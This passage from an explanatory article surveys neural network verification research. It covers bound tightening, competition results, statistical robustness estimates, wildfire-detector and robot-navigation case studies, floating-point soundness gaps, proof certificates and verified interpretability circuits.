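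This speed comes with looser bounds, which lead to more branches. Recomputing the bounds of every hidden unit after each split would take too long, so the program normally keeps those from the start of the search. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster way to update them. Each split adds a constraint that rules out part of the input region. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1 and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, neither input can be above 0, so the program shrinks the region and tightens the stored bounds to match. In one case reported in the paper, this took 0.3 seconds per branch, while a full recomputation took 10 seconds. On some benchmarks it removed up to 96% of the branches.

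Katz's group has concentrated on making each set of bounds more useful. The usual triangle approximation treats each ReLU separately, and Shmuel and Katz added constraints that link several units. Computing these constraints for nearly all units was so slow that Marabou solved only 94 of 344 queries, compared with 202 with its usual bounds. It solved 301 when the constraints were computed for only a few promising units. Shmuel and Katz list support for graphics processors as future work.

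### Reusing conflicts

A 2026 method by Raya Elsaleh, Liam Davis, Haoze Wu and Katz carries conflicts from one query to the next, but it saves time only when the queries are closely related. A search for the largest safe region around an image tries larger and smaller regions in turn. Conflicts carry over only to smaller regions, so for each query Marabou can reuse only the conflicts it found in earlier queries on larger regions.

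For this task, Elsaleh and colleagues reported a 1.35-fold speed-up, from an average of 316 seconds to 234. The 1.9-fold gain mentioned earlier came from queries about a spacecraft docking controller, in which Marabou repeatedly split the input region. When the task was to find a small set of pixels that guarantees a classification, the final sets were hardly smaller, at 844 pixels instead of 849. Recording conflicts also takes time, and in the first 20 seconds of this task the ordinary version was sometimes slightly ahead.

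These gains are useful, but the starting point was low. In the search for safe regions, the team tested 1,000 images on a digit-recognition network with two layers of 256 units. Marabou finished within the time limit for 160 images without reuse and 185 with it.

### The frontier in 2026

The best public comparison of verifiers is the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). It had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 11 teams and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 queries in total, in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Many queries are about the robustness of image classifiers. Others are about whether a controller keeps a system stable, or how the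 outputs of two networks compare.

The table lists some of the 2026 benchmarks. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and a network has far more of them than units.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
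| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

A network can be on this list even if verifiers cannot settle most queries about it. The competition's scores are relative, and the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points however few queries it solves. Parameter count alone is also a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, since only two inputs vary in the lattice networks.

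α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which its developers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Marabou was not among the 13 entrants. It had come second in 2023, ahead of every other tool that did without a graphics processor. In 2026 the top eight tools all ran on machines with one, though fifth-placed NNV did most of its work on the ordinary processor. The best tool on a machine without one came ninth. This was SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits.

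Current language models are far beyond this range. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16. The vision transformers in the table are closer to language models in design, but the largest has only 76,000 parameters. The sentence classifier is smaller than an ACAS Xu network.

In the CORDIS summary of his ERC project, Katz promised a framework that would go beyond medium-sized networks and handle ones "orders of magnitude larger than is possible today". He planned to do this by pruning the search and developing new forms of abstraction.

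Verifiers have become much better on networks of a given size, but the promised jump in scale has not happened yet. The published gains are mostly in speed and in the number of queries solved. Shmuel and Katz's study, which the project helped to fund, used digit-recognition networks with a few hundred units. The largest network in the 2026 competition comes from a benchmark from 2022, the year before the grant.

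### Estimating robustness instead

Some verifiers fall back on statistical methods when a network is too large. NNV includes a sampling method that handles larger networks but, as Ladner and colleagues note, gives only probabilistic guarantees. Katz's group has made a similar choice for language models.

Natan Levy and Katz introduced RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) in 2021. RoMA makes many randomly changed copies of an input, runs the network on each and records the highest confidence it assigns to any wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to these values, after transforming them if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often a random change would cause a confident mistake. In 2025 Levy, Adiel Ashrov and Katz adapted the method to language models. RoMA doesn't need the network's weights or split on its units, so its running time depends mainly on how long the network takes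 to answer and how many samples the user wants.

The result is an estimate because it depends on the sample and on how well the curve fits the rare, extreme values. The narrow spike described earlier, between x = 0.5001 and x = 0.5003, takes up one ten-thousandth of the range from −1 to 1. A thousand random inputs would all miss it about 90% of the time. A curve fitted to those outputs would then give no sign of the spike.

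## What a proof about a network does and does not guarantee

An UNSAT answer establishes a fact about a formula. Whether this makes an aircraft or a fire detector safer depends on whether the engineers chose the right condition, the running network matches its equations, and the verifier worked correctly.

### The missing specification

A trained network comes without a specification. Its training examples show what it should do for particular inputs, and engineers often train a network because they can't state the general rule. Katz took part in a project, led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya, on this "problem of the missing spec". The project's page at Imperial College London describes networks as only approximately correct and only as good as their data, which makes it hard even to define a bug.

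Even for ACAS Xu, where a specification is comparatively easy to write, the team dropped one requirement after 35 networks had violated it. For image networks, researchers usually fall back on adversarial robustness. But in a 2022 paper on Elbit's wildfire detector, Refaeli and colleagues reported that robustness was of limited interest to potential clients. The team would ideally prove that the network recognises every possible wildfire in every possible image, but that is hard to express as a formula. Clients also wanted a narrower guarantee that if the system detects a small fire in a scene, it should detect a stronger one there.

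### Turning a stronger fire into a query

The 2026 veriFIRE study makes this requirement precise. The network f that scores suspicious patches receives two infrared frames of 25 by 25 pixels, an earlier one without a fire (b₁) and the current one (b₂). Refaeli and colleagues add a fire pattern t to the current frame and scale it by an intensity α:

$$x(\alpha) = (b_1,\; b_2 + \alpha t)$$

Monotonicity then requires

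$$f(x(\alpha)) \ge f(x(1)) \quad \text{for all } \alpha \in [1, 2].$$

In an ordinary robustness query, every pixel varies separately within its own range. Most images in such a region would not show a stronger fire, so the team put an extra layer with a single input s in front of the network. The layer multiplies s by the fire pattern and adds the background. If two pixels have background values of 3 and 5 and pattern values of 0.2 and 1, the layer outputs 3 + 0.2s and 5 + s. These are weighted sums like those in any other layer, so a standard verifier can handle the combined network. Writing L(s) for the layer's output, the query is

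$$\exists s \in [1, 2] : f(L(s)) < f(L(1)).$$

The team used α,β-CROWN, which settled all 2,011 queries in an average of just under four minutes each. It proved the property in 1,134 cases (56%) and found counterexamples in the other 877 (44%), where some stronger version of the fire gets a lower score than the original. Some of these violations may be harmless, because any drop in the score counts as a violation, even if the score stays above the alarm threshold.

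The proofs also have gaps. The 2022 definition compared every pair of intensities, whereas the 2026 version compares each intensity only with the starting one. Under the 2026 version, the score may rise until α is 1.5 and then fall, as long as it never drops below its starting value. If the original fire scores below the alarm threshold, the proof doesn't guarantee an alarm at any intensity.

Each proof also covers only one scene, with one background and one fire pattern, at every intensity from 1 to 2. The 2022 paper defined a global version covering all scenes and described it as significantly harder to prove. Without such a proof, engineers have to treat the 2,011 cases as a sample and assume that the scenes an aircraft flies over in service will resemble them, which is the kind of assumption Katz's argument for proof was meant to avoid.

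### A proof that depends on an imitation of the sensor

The study's other property concerns blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its energy over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Manufacturing differences make the spread vary from one sensor to another. The detector's score should stay at or above the alarm threshold τ despite this variation:

$$f\bigl(E_b(I \cdot \psi(u, v, \sigma))\bigr) \ge \tau \quad \text{for all } (u,v) \in X,\ \sigma \in \Sigma,\ I \in [I_0, I_1]$$

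Here u and v give the fire's position within the central pixel, σ is the amount of blur and I is the fire's intensity. The sensor manufacturer's function ψ computes the patch, and E_b inserts it into the background b.

The function ψ is a nonlinear simulation that current verifiers can't easily process, so the team trained a second network to approximate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The second network's errors on training and validation data were smaller than the sensor's noise. But tests on samples can't show that the errors are small everywhere, and even small errors can matter, because tiny changes to an input can change a network's answer. A proof about blur therefore applies directly to the patches the second network produces, and to the real sensor's patches only if the differences between them don't change the detector's answer. Refaeli and colleagues plan to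 verify the second network as well.

With a four-hour limit and a graphics processor for each query, α,β-CROWN proved the blur property in 548 cases, found 212 counterexamples and ran out of time on 1,251. The paper gives the number of queries as 1,698, but these results add up to 2,011. On average, finding a counterexample took 44 seconds and completing a proof took more than two hours. The team examines the counterexamples to learn which backgrounds or fire patterns lead to failures, and uses them to choose new training data.

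### When the counterexample is the useful result

The main results of one robot navigation study were counterexamples. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi, Katz and colleagues trained 780 control networks for the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, and kept only those that succeeded at least 96% of the time in training. Each network had two hidden layers of 16 units and chose between moving forward, turning left and turning right.

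The team used Marabou to check six properties, three about collisions and three about endless loops. In the simplest loop, the robot turns left, then right, and ends up with the same sensor readings as before. The network always responds the same way to the same readings, so the robot repeats these turns forever. The query for this loop uses two copies of the network, one for each turn. These are easy to link because the robot's seven distance sensors are 30 degrees apart and each turn is 30 degrees, so a turn shifts the readings along by one sensor and adds only one new reading.

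Marabou found that 619 of the 780 networks could enter this loop and that 778 violated at least one of the six properties. It also found 2,126 violations of the collision properties, while a gradient-based search, which repeatedly adjusts an input towards a violation, found 1,421. Experiments on a physical robot confirmed that the networks Marabou flagged misbehaved.

The team could not choose between the networks by their success rates in training, but the counterexamples gave it grounds to reject nearly all of them. Of the two that remained, one would move forward only when an obstacle was twice as far away as the other required. None of the six properties covered this difference.

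A counterexample can also reveal a mistake in the specification, as happened with ACAS Xu, but a proof that a network meets a badly chosen requirement does not reveal that the requirement is wrong.

### The network as it runs

Most verifiers model a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart.

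Suppose a hidden unit adds 100,000,000 to its input and the output layer subtracts the same number. In exact arithmetic the network returns its input, so a verifier can prove that inputs from 0 to 5 never give an output above 5. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, an input of 5 gives 100,000,005, which rounds to 100,000,008, so the output is 8. A program that combined the two constants first would return 5, so the result also depends on the order of the operations.

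Rounding affects verifiers too. The Reluplex algorithm is sound on paper, but the program that ran it used floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 simplex steps, the program measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues wrote that this increased their confidence in the results but "does not guarantee soundness".

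Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to exploit this gap in image classifiers that had passed the robustness check of MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened an image until the network only just passed the check for that image. They then used MIPVerify to find the nearby image that came closest to changing the network's answer, and added tiny random changes to see whether rounding would change it. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same calculations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the running network classified differently, although MIPVerify had ruled this out.

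Their starting images were artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations around unaltered test images. Borderline cases also arise in normal use, such as when an engineer searches for the largest safe region around an input, because the proof only just succeeds at that size.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, helps to show how much floating-point arithmetic matters in practice. He tested a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic. It calculates a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as the input changes, then checks that the winning class is far enough ahead. For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for input changes of about two millionths or less. His search found none among the test images at the sizes of change that users care about.

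An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to every unit in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the example above. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. Rounding therefore seems a minor concern when a network comes from a trusted team and its proof leaves some margin, but a regulator who receives a network from someone else has more reason to worry.

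Murray addresses this by computing how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the region and requiring the winning class to lead by correspondingly more. His certifier still takes only milliseconds per image, and on most of his networks it loses few valid certificates. However, it checks only the robustness of fully connected networks, while Marabou can check a wider range of properties.

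### Checking the verifier's answer

Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the counterexample through the network. An UNSAT answer can't be checked this way, and verifiers are complicated programs that can contain bugs. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), which Katz co-wrote, therefore extends Marabou to produce a proof certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check.

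The certificate has the same structure as the search tree. At each leaf, where Marabou has found a contradiction, the certificate stores a list of weights, one for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its weight and adds the results. If the variable bounds make it impossible for the sum to equal zero, that branch has no solution.

Take the earlier query about the two-unit network, with x between −1 and 1 and an output y of at least 1.5. In the branch where the first unit is active, x is at least 0, so the second unit's output f₂ must be 0. Giving three of the equations a weight of 1 yields

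$$(y - f_1 - f_2) + (f_1 - b_1) + (b_1 - x) = y - f_2 - x = 0.$$

But y is at least 1.5, f₂ is 0 and x is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.5. A similar sum rules out the other branch. The checker, which doesn't have to search for anything, also confirms that the two branches cover both states of the unit and that facts such as f₂ = 0 follow from a fixed list of rules.

Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 ACAS Xu queries, and Marabou answered UNSAT on 113 of them. The certificates for those answers had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and the checker accepted all but 77. A proof is complete only if every leaf passes, so only 97 of the 113 certificates were fully verified. The team gave the 77 failed leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed each contradiction in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right in those cases too. Recording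 the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, although the team had to switch off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds. The certificates also left out the simplifications that Marabou makes before the search begins.

The checker must also be trustworthy. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it too can make rounding errors. In 2024, Wu and colleagues reported that an exact, formally verified checker was under development.

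Certificate size is another difficulty. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (2025)* notes that a certificate grows with the number of splits. Much of a typical certificate is also unnecessary, because Marabou records every fact it derives from a ReLU, even those it never uses.

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work backwards from each contradiction and delete the facts it doesn't depend on. They then look for contradictions that hold by more than they need to. In the example above, the left side only had to differ from 0, but it was at least 0.5. If the sum stays above 0 when a looser original bound replaces a derived one, the proof doesn't need the derived bound.

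On ACAS Xu, these two steps made certificates 82% smaller on average and cut the checking time from 66 seconds to 8, but verification took 11% longer. Of 180 queries, the number on which Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory fell from 57 to 11, and the number it solved rose from 123 to 148. The team included every competition benchmark that Marabou could reasonably handle while recording proofs, and the largest network in the study's image-classification tests had seven layers of 250 units.

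### Proofs about a network's internal circuits

Katz's group has also begun to apply verification to explanations of networks. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out how a network produces its answers, often by looking for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they typically replace the values of all the other units with constants and compare the outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. The circuit may match the network on those samples but differ from it on nearby inputs.

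Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. A verifier then checks whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a chosen tolerance δ in a region Z around the sample inputs. If the answer is UNSAT, then

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z,$$

where f_C is the circuit and f_G the full network. A related check replaces the constants with any values that the other units could take for inputs in a chosen region.

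The search starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the guarantee still holds. On a handwritten-digit network, the search took about ten minutes per circuit and left an average of 16 units. A search that relied on samples took a third of a second and left 13, but only 19% of its circuits met the guarantee throughout the region. On the other three networks, that share ranged from 10% to 47%.

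Removing parts one at a time doesn't always produce the smallest circuit. Suppose a circuit has three parts that output p, q and q, and combines them with exclusive or. The two q's cancel, leaving p. Removing any single part changes the result, but removing both q parts does not. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions under which a circuit that meets the guarantee still meets it after parts are added. Under those conditions, removing parts one at a time ends with a circuit from which no part or group of parts can be removed without losing the guarantee.

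The guarantee concerns outputs, so a researcher could still misunderstand what the circuit computes. The experiments covered only small image networks of the kind used in verification competitions, and in one of them a single circuit took about 50 minutes.
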